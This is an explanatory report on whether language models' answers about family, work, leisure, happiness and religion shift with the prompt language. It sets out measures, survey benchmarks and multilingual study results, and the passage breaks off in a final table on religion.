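# How language models' answers about the good life change with the language of the prompt

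## The question and how it is tested

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on how to live, and they ask in many languages. Suppose someone with a good job in the city asks whether to give it up and move back to the town, several hours away, where their parents are growing old. One person types this question in English and another types it in Hindi, and neither mentions a country. The model might weigh the job against the parents the same way in both replies, or it might give the parents more weight in Hindi.

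Researchers have compared models' answers across languages in many ways, using survey questions, personal dilemmas and requests for everyday advice. They study what a model says about happiness, success or meaning, or about how much family, work, money, faith and freedom should count in a life. Psychologists often place such answers between an individualist view of the good life, which centres on personal choice and achievement, and an interdependent one, which centres on family, harmony and duty. The main question is whether a model prompted in Hindi gives roughly the answer that Hindi speakers would give, or the same answer it would give in any other language, expressed in Hindi.

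### What a language model is

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The model learns to do this from examples rather than handwritten rules. Developers run a large network of adjustable numbers over an enormous collection of text and change the numbers little by little, so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable.

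A second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements in capability have come increasingly from such post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Either stage could affect answers about the good life. The leading models seem to learn mainly from English text, as *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) notes, although companies disclose too little for outsiders to be certain. Raters also bring their own ideas of what good advice sounds like.

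A language model can answer in many languages because it is trained on text in many languages and uses the same parameters for all of them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows part of how this works in Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

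A model that uses the same concepts in every language could hold one view everywhere, or it could use the language of the prompt as a clue and give different views. The opposite of "small" is the same in every language, but populations disagree about what a child owes ageing parents.

### Two hypotheses and a rival explanation

The first hypothesis, cultural adaptation, is that the model uses the prompt language as evidence about who is asking and shifts its answers towards what speakers of that language tend to believe. If this is right, answers should differ between languages in the same direction as the populations' beliefs differ, and by a similar amount. Telling the model the user's country should change the answers little when the language already indicates which country that is.

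The alternative is that the model has one set of answers about the good life, and the prompt language changes little except the wording. Its answers should then be nearly identical across languages, and they should fit the values of some populations well and others badly. The values behind these answers might be American, but they could also be a blend that matches no country.

A model that shows the same profile in every language may still know about other cultures. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answered orange, as an American would. Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The model had the local knowledge, but a question in Japanese was not enough to bring it out. Something similar could be true of what models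 know about family duty, though a dilemma about parents has no correct answer to check against.

A third possibility is that answers differ between languages for reasons unrelated to culture. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, put dilemmas about Chinese social values to models in six languages and found that the models made different choices on the same dilemma depending on the language. This is evidence against a strictly fixed profile, but it does not show adaptation, because arbitrary variation would also produce different choices.

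Changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning can greatly alter a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. A change of language can have a similar arbitrary effect, since translation alters much besides the implied culture.

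*LLMs and Cultural Values* documents several such side effects:

- Official translations of a survey can differ in meaning. "Having casual sex" became, in the German version, sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which is narrower and invites a harsher judgement.
- Models sometimes answer as machines. GPT-4 rated leisure time either very important or not at all important, and explained the low rating by saying that an AI needs no leisure.
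- Some replies are unusable, and their number depends on the language. Even when the prompt told it to reply from the perspective of a human, GPT-4 gave a valid reply to 92% of the prompts in Japanese and 36% in Persian. Averages over the surviving replies can therefore rest on different questions.

### Three measures

Three quantities distinguish these possibilities. M(L) is the model's average answer in language L, and P(L) is the matching population's average survey answer on the same scale.

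**Language shift** = M(L) − M(English)

**Survey gap** = M(L) − P(L)

**Reproduced difference** = [M(A) − M(B)] / [P(A) − P(B)], for two languages A and B

The language shift measures whether the model's answer changes with the language of the prompt, and the survey gap measures how far that answer is from the survey answers of the people concerned. Reproduced difference, a measure devised for this report and not a standard statistic, is the share of the difference between two populations that reappears between the model's answers in their two languages. A value of 1 means the model reproduces the full difference, and 0 means it answers the same way in both languages.

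An invented example shows why one number is not enough. On a scale from 1 (parents come first) to 5 (the career comes first), population A averages 2.0 and population B, which speaks English, averages 4.0. The model answers 3.8 in A's language and 4.0 in English. The language shift of −0.2 is in the right direction, but it is only a tenth the size of the 2.0-point difference between the populations. The model's answer is exactly right for population B but 1.8 points too high for population A. The table compares this case with other answers the model might have given.

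| Model's answer in A's language | Model's answer in B's language | Reproduced difference | Survey gap for A | Survey gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 |

A model that answers 3.0 and 5.0 reproduces the human difference exactly but is one point too individualist for both populations. In general, reproduced difference equals 1 whenever the survey gap is the same in both languages, whatever its size. A negative value means the model's answers shifted in the opposite direction to the human difference, and a value above 1 means they exaggerated it, as a stereotype would. The ratio also becomes unreliable when two populations barely differ. If they average 3.0 and 3.1, for example, a shift of only 0.2 in the model's answers gives a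 reproduced difference of 2.

A small survey gap does not necessarily mean that a model has adapted to a country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with human scores from 20 countries and found the smallest gap for India. India's gap was small because the models' answers for every country clustered around a middle position, which is close to India's scores. The researchers therefore proposed a "deviation ratio", which compares distance from the global average with the model's error. The United States had the highest ratio, 1.99, while India's was 1.02, about the same as Japan's and Spain's.

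Asseri and Asseri (2026) use a measure closer to reproduced difference in *Calibrated to Whom?*. They asked JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text, to answer as Saudi and as American respondents. They then computed what share of the published difference between the two countries its answers reproduced, across six dimensions of culture. With a single dimension, their formula reduces to the ratio above, except that it compares nationalities instead of prompt languages. In English, JEV reproduced 87% of the human difference along its overall direction. But its full pattern across the six dimensions differed from the human pattern by 62% of the size of the human difference, largely because JEV placed Saudis below Americans on long-term orientation, while the published scores place them slightly above. A high overall share can hide a reversal on one question,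 so it is safest to compute reproduced difference separately for each question.

### Separating language from country

Many experiments add country framing, an explicit cue such as "I am from India". If researchers add the cue and change the language at the same time, they can't tell which one changed the answer. They can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations. For India, these are the question in English, the question in Hindi, and each of those with "I am from India" added in the same language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses this design in a ten-country audit. One of its dilemmas, about an eldest child with ageing parents and a job offer abroad, is similar to the question above.

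| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Hindi against English, no country named | The effect of prompt language alone (the language shift) |
| English with India named against English without | The effect of country framing alone |
| Hindi against English, India named in both | What the language adds once the model has the country |
| Hindi with India named against Hindi without | What the country adds once the model has the language |

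Under full adaptation, a Hindi prompt that names no country would get the same answer as a Hindi prompt that includes "I am from India." Under a single profile, it would get the same answer as an English prompt that names no country, and adding India might or might not change that answer. Comparing Hindi and English prompts that both name India is the cleanest test in one respect, since only the language varies, but a null result would be ambiguous. A model that adapts fully to either cue would also show no difference, because the stated country already provides all the information the language could. The comparison without a country is more relevant to ordinary users, who seldom say where they are from.

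The design does not separate every influence on the answers. The baseline, an English prompt that names no country, is not neutral, because English is also spoken by particular populations. Languages also rarely match countries one to one, so a Spanish prompt could come from Mexico, Spain or Peru. The wording of the country cue matters too. "I am from India" gives the model information about the person it is advising, whereas "answer as a person living in India" is an instruction to imitate someone, and a sensible adviser might respond differently to the two. Finally, models usually reply in the language of the question. They did so 99.2% of the time in *Same question, different history* (2026), an experiment on whom models credit in historical disputes. An ordinary language shift therefore combines the effect of reading a language with the effect of writing in it.

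### Telling a language shift from chance

Because a model draws each word from a set of probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each question 12 times under slightly varied settings, and on average 87% of the replies matched the most common one. The figure was 76% for the least consistent model, a version of Meta's Llama. Someone who asks once in English and once in Hindi could easily mistake this variation for a cultural difference.

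The invented example shows how many answers are needed to detect a small shift. Suppose single answers scatter around their average with a standard deviation s of 0.6 points, and the researcher draws n independent answers in each language. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is s × √(2/n). With one answer per language it is 0.85, so a shift of 0.2 is too small to detect reliably. With 12 it is 0.24, still larger than the shift. With 100 it falls to 0.085, and the shift is more than twice the standard error.

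Setting the temperature to zero makes the model nearly always take the most probable word, so repeated runs agree because they are almost the same draw. Counting them as separate observations overstates the evidence. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) make this point in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They put political questions to five models in English, Spanish and French, with four runs per language at a temperature of 0.5, and compared each shift between languages with that shift's variation from run to run. The shifts that did not depend on a few questionnaire items were all more than twice as large as that variation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for simulated survey respondents. Switching between Lithuanian and English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 scale points, about five times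 the difference between runs.

Repeating an experiment helps rule out chance, but a skewed translation would affect every run. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore repeated theirs with a new machine translation of the questionnaire. Of the 13 shifts that had looked robust, 12 kept their direction and remained robust, while one shrank and was no longer robust. Asseri and Asseri instead mixed languages within a prompt. JEV had reproduced less of the Saudi–American difference in Arabic than in English. When they paired English descriptions of the respondent with Arabic questions, and the reverse, the weaker result appeared mainly with the Arabic questions. The wording of the survey items, or the way the model processes them, accounted for more of the effect than the language used to describe the respondent.

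## What surveys say about the good life in different populations

Calculating the survey gap or the reproduced difference requires P(L), the average answer of the people who speak the language. Most researchers take it from the World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, consists of 64 national surveys with more than 80,000 respondents in total. The organisers prefer random samples of the population aged 18 and over, and about 84% of the interviews took place in person.

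Interviewers must read every question exactly as written, in the same order. These are the items in the World Values Survey's English master questionnaire that bear most directly on the good life:

| Item | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Q1–Q6 | "For each of the following, indicate how important it is in your life": family, friends, leisure time, politics, work, religion | 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important) |
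| Q38 | "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents" | 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly) |
| Q41 | "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time" | 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly) |
| Q46 | "Taking all things together, would you say you are" | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) |
| Q49 | "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" | 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied) |

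A low number means more importance on Q1 to Q6 and more happiness on Q46, but less satisfaction on Q49.

### What people call important

Family is the least informative of the six. In all but six countries, more than 80% of people call it very important, according to Our World in Data's *Family is very important to people around the world*. A model that answered "very important" in every language would therefore be close to people's answers almost everywhere, whether or not it had adapted to each population.

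Populations differ more on leisure. In the World Values Survey's American sample of 2,596 people, 38.8% called leisure time very important, against 21.3% in its Chinese sample of 3,036. These percentages are unweighted, so they aren't corrected for a lopsided sample. On the 1-to-4 scale, the American answers average 1.73 and the Chinese answers 2.08, a difference of 0.35 points. If a model's answers varied as much as those in the previous section's invented example, 12 answers per language would be too few to detect a shift of that size reliably, while 100 would be plenty.

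The 0.35-point difference between the American and Chinese averages is only about half the standard deviation of the answers within either country. About 11% of Americans call leisure not very or not at all important, and 72% of Chinese respondents call it very or rather important. A model's answers could match both averages and still be wrong about many of its users.

Comparisons of how much people value work can depend on the exact wording of the survey. Fortune (2023) reports that 80% of people in the United States and 94% in France call work very or rather important. The British figure, 73%, is the lowest of the 24 countries in King's College London's *What the world thinks about work*. But the French data come from a sister project, the European Values Study, whose English questionnaire uses "quite important" instead of "rather important" and "not important" instead of "not very important".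 Someone lukewarm about work might choose "not very important" if it were offered, but prefer "quite important" to "not important". This could explain some of the 14-point difference between France and the United States, depending on the French translation of the options.

Japanese respondents rate work highly on one survey question and low on another. In the 2005–2008 wave of the World Values Survey, 49.2% of Japanese respondents called work very important, compared with 32.6% of Americans, according to the online compilation *World value survey results*. In more recent data, only 10% of people in Japan agreed that work should always come first, compared with 22% in Britain, as City AM's *Brits among least likely to say work important to them, survey finds* reports. The World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) also lists a preference for leisure and a comparatively low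 importance of work. Attitudes may have changed in the more than ten years between the two results, but the questions also differ, since someone can consider work very important without thinking it should always come first. A model that relied on the stereotype of the hardworking Japanese employee would match the older result but not the newer one.

Friendship is an exception to the usual contrast between individualist and interdependent societies. Our World in Data (2024) reports that 65% of people in Sweden and 51% in the United States call friends very important, compared with 42% in Indonesia and 17% in Peru. Giving friends more weight in Spanish than in English, on the assumption that Spanish speakers value relationships more, would make a model's Spanish answers less like those of Peruvians.

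### How happy people want to be

Q46 and Q49 ask people how their lives are going, not what they want from life. In an Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 91% of Chinese respondents said they were happy, the highest share of any country polled, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thanks to family and friends, Chinese are the happiest people*. A later Ipsos poll, worded almost the same as Q46, found that 88% of Indians and 60% of Japanese said they were very or rather happy. These figures don't measure how much happiness people think a good life should contain. A language model has no life of its own to rate, so its answer to a question like Q46 is at best a guess about someone else's life.

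Psychologists therefore also ask people about their ideals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* describes two 2018 studies by Hornsey, Bain and colleagues. In the first, 2,392 people said how much happiness, freedom, pleasure and several other good things they would ideally have, and on average they chose 70% to 80% of the possible amount. Ideals were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan than in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States.

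The researchers attribute this to holism, a way of thinking with roots in Buddhism, Hinduism and Confucianism that accepts contradiction and constant change. If good and bad belong together, unbroken happiness is not an obvious goal. Their second study, of 6,874 people in 27 countries, helped to separate holism from collectivism, which puts the group before the individual. Indonesia and the Philippines are collectivist but not holistic, and they ranked third and fourth highest for wanting the maximum.

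In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2024), Krys, Kostoula and colleagues reanalysed two large studies of ideal life satisfaction, with respondents from 61 countries. They concluded that societies whose members aim for maximum happiness tend to be WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), the kind of society that most psychology has studied. The researchers suggest that the Gulf Stream gave north-western Europe a mild climate, which made life there less precarious than elsewhere and allowed people to make happiness a goal.

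Earlier work by Krys and colleagues, summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, found that at the extremes, over 80% of participants in Germany and Iceland put their ideal level of happiness above "very happy", while 70% of those in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan put it below. But only 15% of the whole sample of about 13,000 people chose the maximum.

The English-speaking countries fit the claim less well. *Family First* (Krys, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) lists average ideals for personal life satisfaction in 49 countries. Germany (7.91) and Iceland (7.90) are near the top, and Japan (5.32) is at the bottom. But the United States (6.57) is slightly below the overall average of 6.71 and barely above China (6.49). Australia (5.47) is close to Japan, while Mexico and Chile both exceed 7. If American students' answers reflect wider American views, a language model that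 defaults to those views would not necessarily treat maximum happiness as the ideal.

### Family happiness and personal happiness

*Family First* mainly examines whether people value their family's happiness above their own. The researchers surveyed 12,819 people between 2017 and 2019. Their average age was 25 and about 83% were students, so these are not national samples like the World Values Survey's.

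Participants estimated how strongly "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements about being satisfied with life, and then with the same statements about that person's family. The researchers subtracted the first rating from the second. They did the same with a scale of interdependent happiness, developed in Japan, which covers harmony with other people. The table gives the life-satisfaction results for five countries. Cohen's d is the difference divided by its standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

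| Country | Ideal for oneself | Ideal for one's family | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.32 | 5.94 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| China | 6.49 | 6.93 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| United States | 6.57 | 6.93 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Germany | 7.91 | 7.98 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| United Kingdom | 7.40 | 7.44 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Family ranked above self in 48 of the 49 countries, with Ghana the narrow exception, but the average effect was only 0.20. Differences between countries accounted for about 2% of the variation between people, so knowing that someone is Chinese or German does very little to predict how that person ranks family against self on this measure.

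Researchers who test language models often pair English with Chinese because they expect an individualist answer in one and an interdependent answer in the other. Here the Chinese and American rows show differences of 0.44 and 0.36. The 0.08 between them is smaller than its standard error of about 0.10, so these samples can't establish that the two populations differ. The reproduced difference is unreliable when the human difference is this small. A shift of only 0.3 points in a model's answers would put it at nearly 4.

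Krys and colleagues found that family mattered more in countries with low relational mobility, where people have few chances to leave old relationships and form new ones. The correlation was −0.45 across the 22 countries with data. They report no strong support for the traditional explanation, which is individualism, but one result slightly weakens that conclusion. The best-known individualism index, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, correlated at only −0.24 with the life-satisfaction difference, but at −0.44 once the researchers held national income constant.

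In *Happiness around the World* (2020), Gardiner, Lee and colleagues examined whether happiness scales measure the same thing everywhere. They gave students in 63 countries both an American scale of independent happiness, which treats happiness as a personal feeling, and the Japanese interdependent scale. Answers to the American scale were more internally consistent in countries that were more WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), while the consistency of answers to the Japanese scale was unrelated to how WEIRD a country was. Both scales were least reliable in Africa and the Middle East. The size of a survey gap for Arabic could therefore have little to do with the model if the human answers used to calculate it are inconsistent.

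### What people mention unprompted

All of these studies use closed questions, with fixed options or a scale. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies an open question about what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives, and sorted the replies by topic. Family was the most common topic in 14 of the 17. The most common topic was health in Spain, material well-being in South Korea, and society in Taiwan.

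In the median country, 38% of people mentioned family when asked an open-ended question about what gives life meaning, well under half the share who call it very important when an interviewer reads it from a list. Leaving family out doesn't mean someone doesn't care about it, because people mention what comes to mind and stop when they feel they have answered. Many respondents in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan named a single source of meaning, which lowers the count for every topic. Chatbots usually name several, so comparing raw mentions would make a model appear to value nearly everything more than people do.

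Open-ended questions can also reveal differences that a list of options might hide. In Pew's survey, 15% of Americans mentioned religion, compared with no more than 5% of people in any of the other 16 places. A model that mentioned religion as often in German or Japanese as Americans do in English would be repeating a rate that Pew found only in the United States.

### The Global Flourishing Study

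*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a project that plans to survey the same people every year for five years. The first wave covered 202,898 people in 22 countries, with a nationally representative sample in each. The countries include the United States, Japan, India, Germany, Egypt, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia. This wave included Hong Kong but not mainland China.

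The study treats flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. Its index has two questions, scored from 0 to 10, in each of six domains:

- happiness and life satisfaction
- physical and mental health
- meaning and purpose
- character, for example whether people can give up some happiness now for more later
- close relationships
- financial security, measured by worry about living expenses and about safety, food or housing

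Without the financial questions, Indonesia had the highest average, 8.47, and Japan the lowest, 5.93. India scored 7.43, the United States 7.18 and Germany 7.10. Like Q49, the index records how people say they are doing, so Japan's low score doesn't mean people there care less about meaning or friendship. The index is therefore a good benchmark when a model is asked to predict people's answers, but a poor one when it is asked what matters in life.

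In preparation for the study, interviewers tested whether people understood the draft questions, which most surveys of values don't do. In March and April 2021, they telephoned 230 people in 22 countries, a slightly different set of countries from the final one, and went through the questions in 19 languages. After certain questions, they asked people to explain in their own words what the question meant. An analysis of five questions, which 116 of these people answered, found a shared core of meaning for each. More than 95% gave an explanation that matched the question, and under 10% had a lot of difficulty with any one question.

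The explanations still varied. In nearly every country, people understood the question about giving up happiness now for more later as being about sacrifice, but in a few countries, including Brazil and Russia, some spoke of leaving one's comfort zone, being patient or losing something. In Egypt, the explanations were so diverse that the analysts could not agree on a common theme. Kenyans took a worthwhile life to mean satisfaction, contentment, or benefit to oneself and others. The interviews covered about five people per country, so they can show that such interpretations exist but not how common they are. The analysts advised researchers to consider treating the same item in two countries as closely related measures rather than identical ones.

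### Words and scales

"Happiness" is especially hard to translate. The German noun *Glück*, for example, also means luck. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that English "happy", which can describe how someone feels about a parking space, is weaker than its usual counterparts in other European languages, such as German *glücklich* and French *heureux*. If she is right, "very happy" describes a stronger feeling in German than in English, and a German who feels exactly as an American does may choose a lower answer on a survey.

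Differences in the strength of translated words affect model experiments in two ways. First, part of the difference between two countries' survey answers may come from the wording. Second, a model's answers may shift with the strength of the word, in the same direction as the human answers, even if the model has no information about what Germans value. This shift would look like cultural adaptation, although it came only from the meaning of the German word.

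People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In a 1995 comparison of students, Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese and Chinese participants chose the midpoint more often than Americans and Canadians did, and that Americans were the most likely to choose the extremes. A cautious rating style would make Japanese respondents' satisfaction look lower than it is and their ideals look more modest.

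Subtracting one rating from another partly corrects for differences in how people use the scale, which is why *Family First* relies on it. If a respondent rates everything half a point low, the ratings of the ideal for the self and the ideal for the family both drop by half a point, and the difference between them stays the same. Researchers could apply the same correction to models by comparing how much higher a model rates family than work in each language, instead of comparing the raw ratings. The correction fails when answers are near the end of the scale. Someone who gives the personal ideal the top score cannot rate the family ideal higher, which may partly explain Germany's small difference.

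### One language, several populations

Comparing a model's answers with survey results requires matching a language to a country, because surveys represent countries and a prompt usually reveals only its language. This is easy for Japanese, which is spoken mostly in Japan, but harder for Spanish. VanderWeele and colleagues found average flourishing of 8.19 in Mexico, 7.79 in Argentina and 7.31 in Spain. Spain's average is 0.88 points from Mexico's and only 0.21 from Germany's. The same model answer in Spanish could therefore be nearly right or almost a point off, depending on which country a researcher uses as the benchmark.

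Surveys of English speakers also differ by country. In *Family First*, American students placed family happiness above personal happiness by 0.36 points, nine times the British difference, although the British sample had only 139 people. For Arabic, the World Values Survey's seventh wave includes separate surveys in Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and other countries, and a prompt in standard written Arabic gives few clues about which one applies. In India, the national average combines speakers of many languages, only some of whom would write a prompt in Hindi.

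Researchers can compare a model's answers with the average survey results of the countries that share a language, weighted by each country's number of speakers, or with each country's results separately. Separate comparisons are more informative, since an average may not describe anyone, but researchers could highlight whichever country makes the model look best unless they choose the comparison in advance.

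### When bilingual people change language

People's answers can also change with the language of the question. Ross, Xun and Wilson tested this in *Language and the Bilingual Self* (2002) by randomly assigning Chinese-born students in Canada to answer in Chinese or English. Those who answered in Chinese described themselves more often in terms of the groups they belonged to, reported lower self-esteem and agreed more with traditional Chinese views. They also made about as many unfavourable as favourable statements about themselves, while those who answered in English made mostly favourable ones, much like the Canadian-born students in the study.

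Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held the same values on average, so the language must have produced the difference. The researchers suggest that bicultural people store two identities separately and that each language activates one of them. The students may instead have adjusted their answers to the audience they imagined. Translating the scale items might explain some of the difference in self-esteem, but hardly the difference in self-descriptions, which the students wrote freely.

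The result also makes the benchmark harder to interpret, because national surveys question Chinese people in Chinese and Americans in English. P(Chinese) − P(English) therefore combines the difference between the populations with any effect the language has on people's answers. This hardly matters for users who write in their country's language, which the survey also used, but it does for a Chinese speaker who writes in English, because their own answers might fall between the two averages.

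## Sixty-three survey questions in eleven languages

*LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and collected 332,640 replies. Thirty-nine of the questions come from the World Values Survey, including the six on the importance of family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion. Another ten of the 39 ask whether acts such as divorce, abortion or casual sex can be justified, and the researchers chose these because countries disagree strongly about them. The remaining 24 questions make up Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which covers topics such as the ideal job, free time and happiness.

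Each language stood for one country: Egypt, Brazil, China, Germany, India (Hindi), Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey or the United States. The researchers used official translations where they existed and machine translation for the rest, and first-language speakers corrected the results. They asked every question in four ways:

- in the country's language, with no further instruction
- in the country's language, asking for a reply "from the perspective of a human"
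- in the country's language, asking for a reply from the perspective of, for example, an Indian person
- in English, asking for a reply from the perspective of an Indian person

The researchers dropped the first version from most of the analysis because the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. The second version, which asks the models to answer as a human, therefore measures the effect of language alone, although few real users ask a chatbot to do this.

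For the United States, the last two versions are the same English text, and the researchers ran both. Any difference between the two sets of answers should be due to chance. On Hofstede's 24 questions, which have five options each, the averages across the ten models differ by a mean of 0.04 points and by 0.13 at most.

### How the study measures closeness

Some questions have four options and others have ten, so the researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is:

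**Rescaled answer** = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

They then calculated Pearson's correlation, r, between the models' average answers (m) and people's average answers (p):

**r** = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. The researchers calculated it across countries, taking one question at a time and checking whether the models' answers differed between the 11 countries as people's answers do. They also calculated it across questions, taking one country at a time and checking whether the models' pattern of answers resembled that of its people.

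A correlation can be high even when the model's answers are far from people's answers. Suppose people in three countries average 1, 2 and 3, and a model answers 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 in their languages. The correlation is 1, but the model's answers differ by only 0.1 from one country's language to the next, while people's averages differ by 1. The model's answer for the first country is also 2 points above the survey average.

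The researchers left out questions that people answer much the same way everywhere, including those on family and friends, because correlations require variation. Of the 23 World Values Survey questions that remained, ten are about whether something can be justified, and only four are about how important something is in a person's life. A finding that a model's answers resemble Germany's is therefore mainly about sexual ethics, death, economics and science.

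### Language against country framing

Changing the language of the prompt changed the answers almost as much as naming a country did. The standard deviation between countries, as a share of the mean, was 0.16 with language alone and 0.18 with country framing in English, compared with 0.21 for people. But the differences produced by language and by country framing matched human differences to different degrees, as the average correlations in the table show.

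| Prompt | Across countries, World Values Survey | Across countries, Hofstede's dimensions | Across questions, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language, as a human | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Country's language, as a person from the country | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| English, as a person from the country | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Naming the country in an English prompt best reproduced the pattern of differences between populations. Naming it in a prompt written in the country's language made the match worse across countries and hardly changed it across questions. Comparing the first two rows shows that adding the country's name improved the match on all three measures. If the models adapted fully to language, those rows would be the same.

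Whatever the prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. When only the prompt's language varied, the average correlations with these four countries ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, while the next highest, with Brazil, was 0.35. Answers in Hindi correlated at 0.25 with those of Indians and at 0.70 with those of Americans. Answers in Chinese correlated at 0.38 with those of Chinese people and at 0.81 with those of Germans. Prompting in a country's own language rather than another raised the correlation with that country by only 0.08 on average, and Russian lowered it by 0.10.

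Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States were the four closest countries for all ten models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and the European model Mistral. Japan is in this group because Japanese people answer these 23 questions much as Germans, Americans and the Dutch do.

India had the lowest average correlation, 0.10, although it had the smallest gap in Sukiennik and colleagues' comparison. The different measures could explain this, because middling answers can be close to India's without rising and falling with them.

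Earlier multilingual studies, which *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews, had produced mixed results. In 2023, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had three early models fill in blanks with words such as "important" or "unimportant" in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages, but the differences didn't match those in surveys of people. In the same year, Cao and colleagues gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ChatGPT. Using a culture's own language generally brought the answers closer to that culture, although they matched the United States best overall. Kharchenko and colleagues (2024) asked five models for advice in dozens of languages. The answers correlated significantly with human scores only for GPT-4o, on individualism, in languages with plenty of training text. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models answered fairly consistently within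 one language but could answer differently in Chinese and English.

### Family, work, leisure and religion

The next table compares average answers on the importance questions, where 1 means very important and 4 means not at all important. The models' averages combine all three kinds of prompt, but the correlations are for language alone.

| Item | People | Models | Correlation across countries |
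|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.13 | 1.03 | not calculated |
| Friends | 1.67 | 1.06 | not calculated |
| Leisure | 1.81 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Work | 1.67 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| Religion | 2.22 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

The study describes the models' answers as mostly neutral, with progressive positions on some social issues. The models rated homosexuality 8.71 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while people averaged 4.64. The answers on family, friends, leisure and work fit neither description. The models called family very important in 98% of replies and rated friends and leisure well above people's averages.

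The results for religion are more like those for the contested social questions, for which the correlations with language alone average 0.39. The models' answers ranged from 1.40 for Egypt to 3.34 for China, so their average of 2.50, exactly the middle of the scale, does not mean they were neutral.

The models' answers about leisure had almost no relation to the differences between populations. Japanese people rate leisure as slightly more important than Americans do (1.64 against 1.73, where lower means more important), but the models gave it less importance for Japan (1.48) than for any other country. They seem to have followed the stereotype of the hardworking Japanese employee. The same stereotype appears in their answers about which qualities children should learn. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work, the lowest share in the 11 countries. The models chose it 51% of the time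 when prompted in Japanese, and were even further off, at 72%, when the same prompt also asked for a Japanese person's view.

Something similar may have happened with independence as a quality for children. In India, 58% of people chose it, but the models chose it in only 25% of their replies for that country. For the United States, the models chose it in 94% of their replies, compared with 55% of people. A stereotype of Indians as interdependent and Americans as individualist would produce both errors.

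### One question worked through

Religion is the only importance question for which the study reports each model's answers when only the prompt's language changes, so it is the best one to compare with the survey. Reproduced difference here uses the United States as the baseline.

| Country and language | People | Country's language | English, country named | Reproduced difference, language | Reproduced difference, country named |
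|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| China, Chinese | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.29 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| India, Hindi | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| United States, English | 2.30 | 2.79 | 2.28 | – | – |

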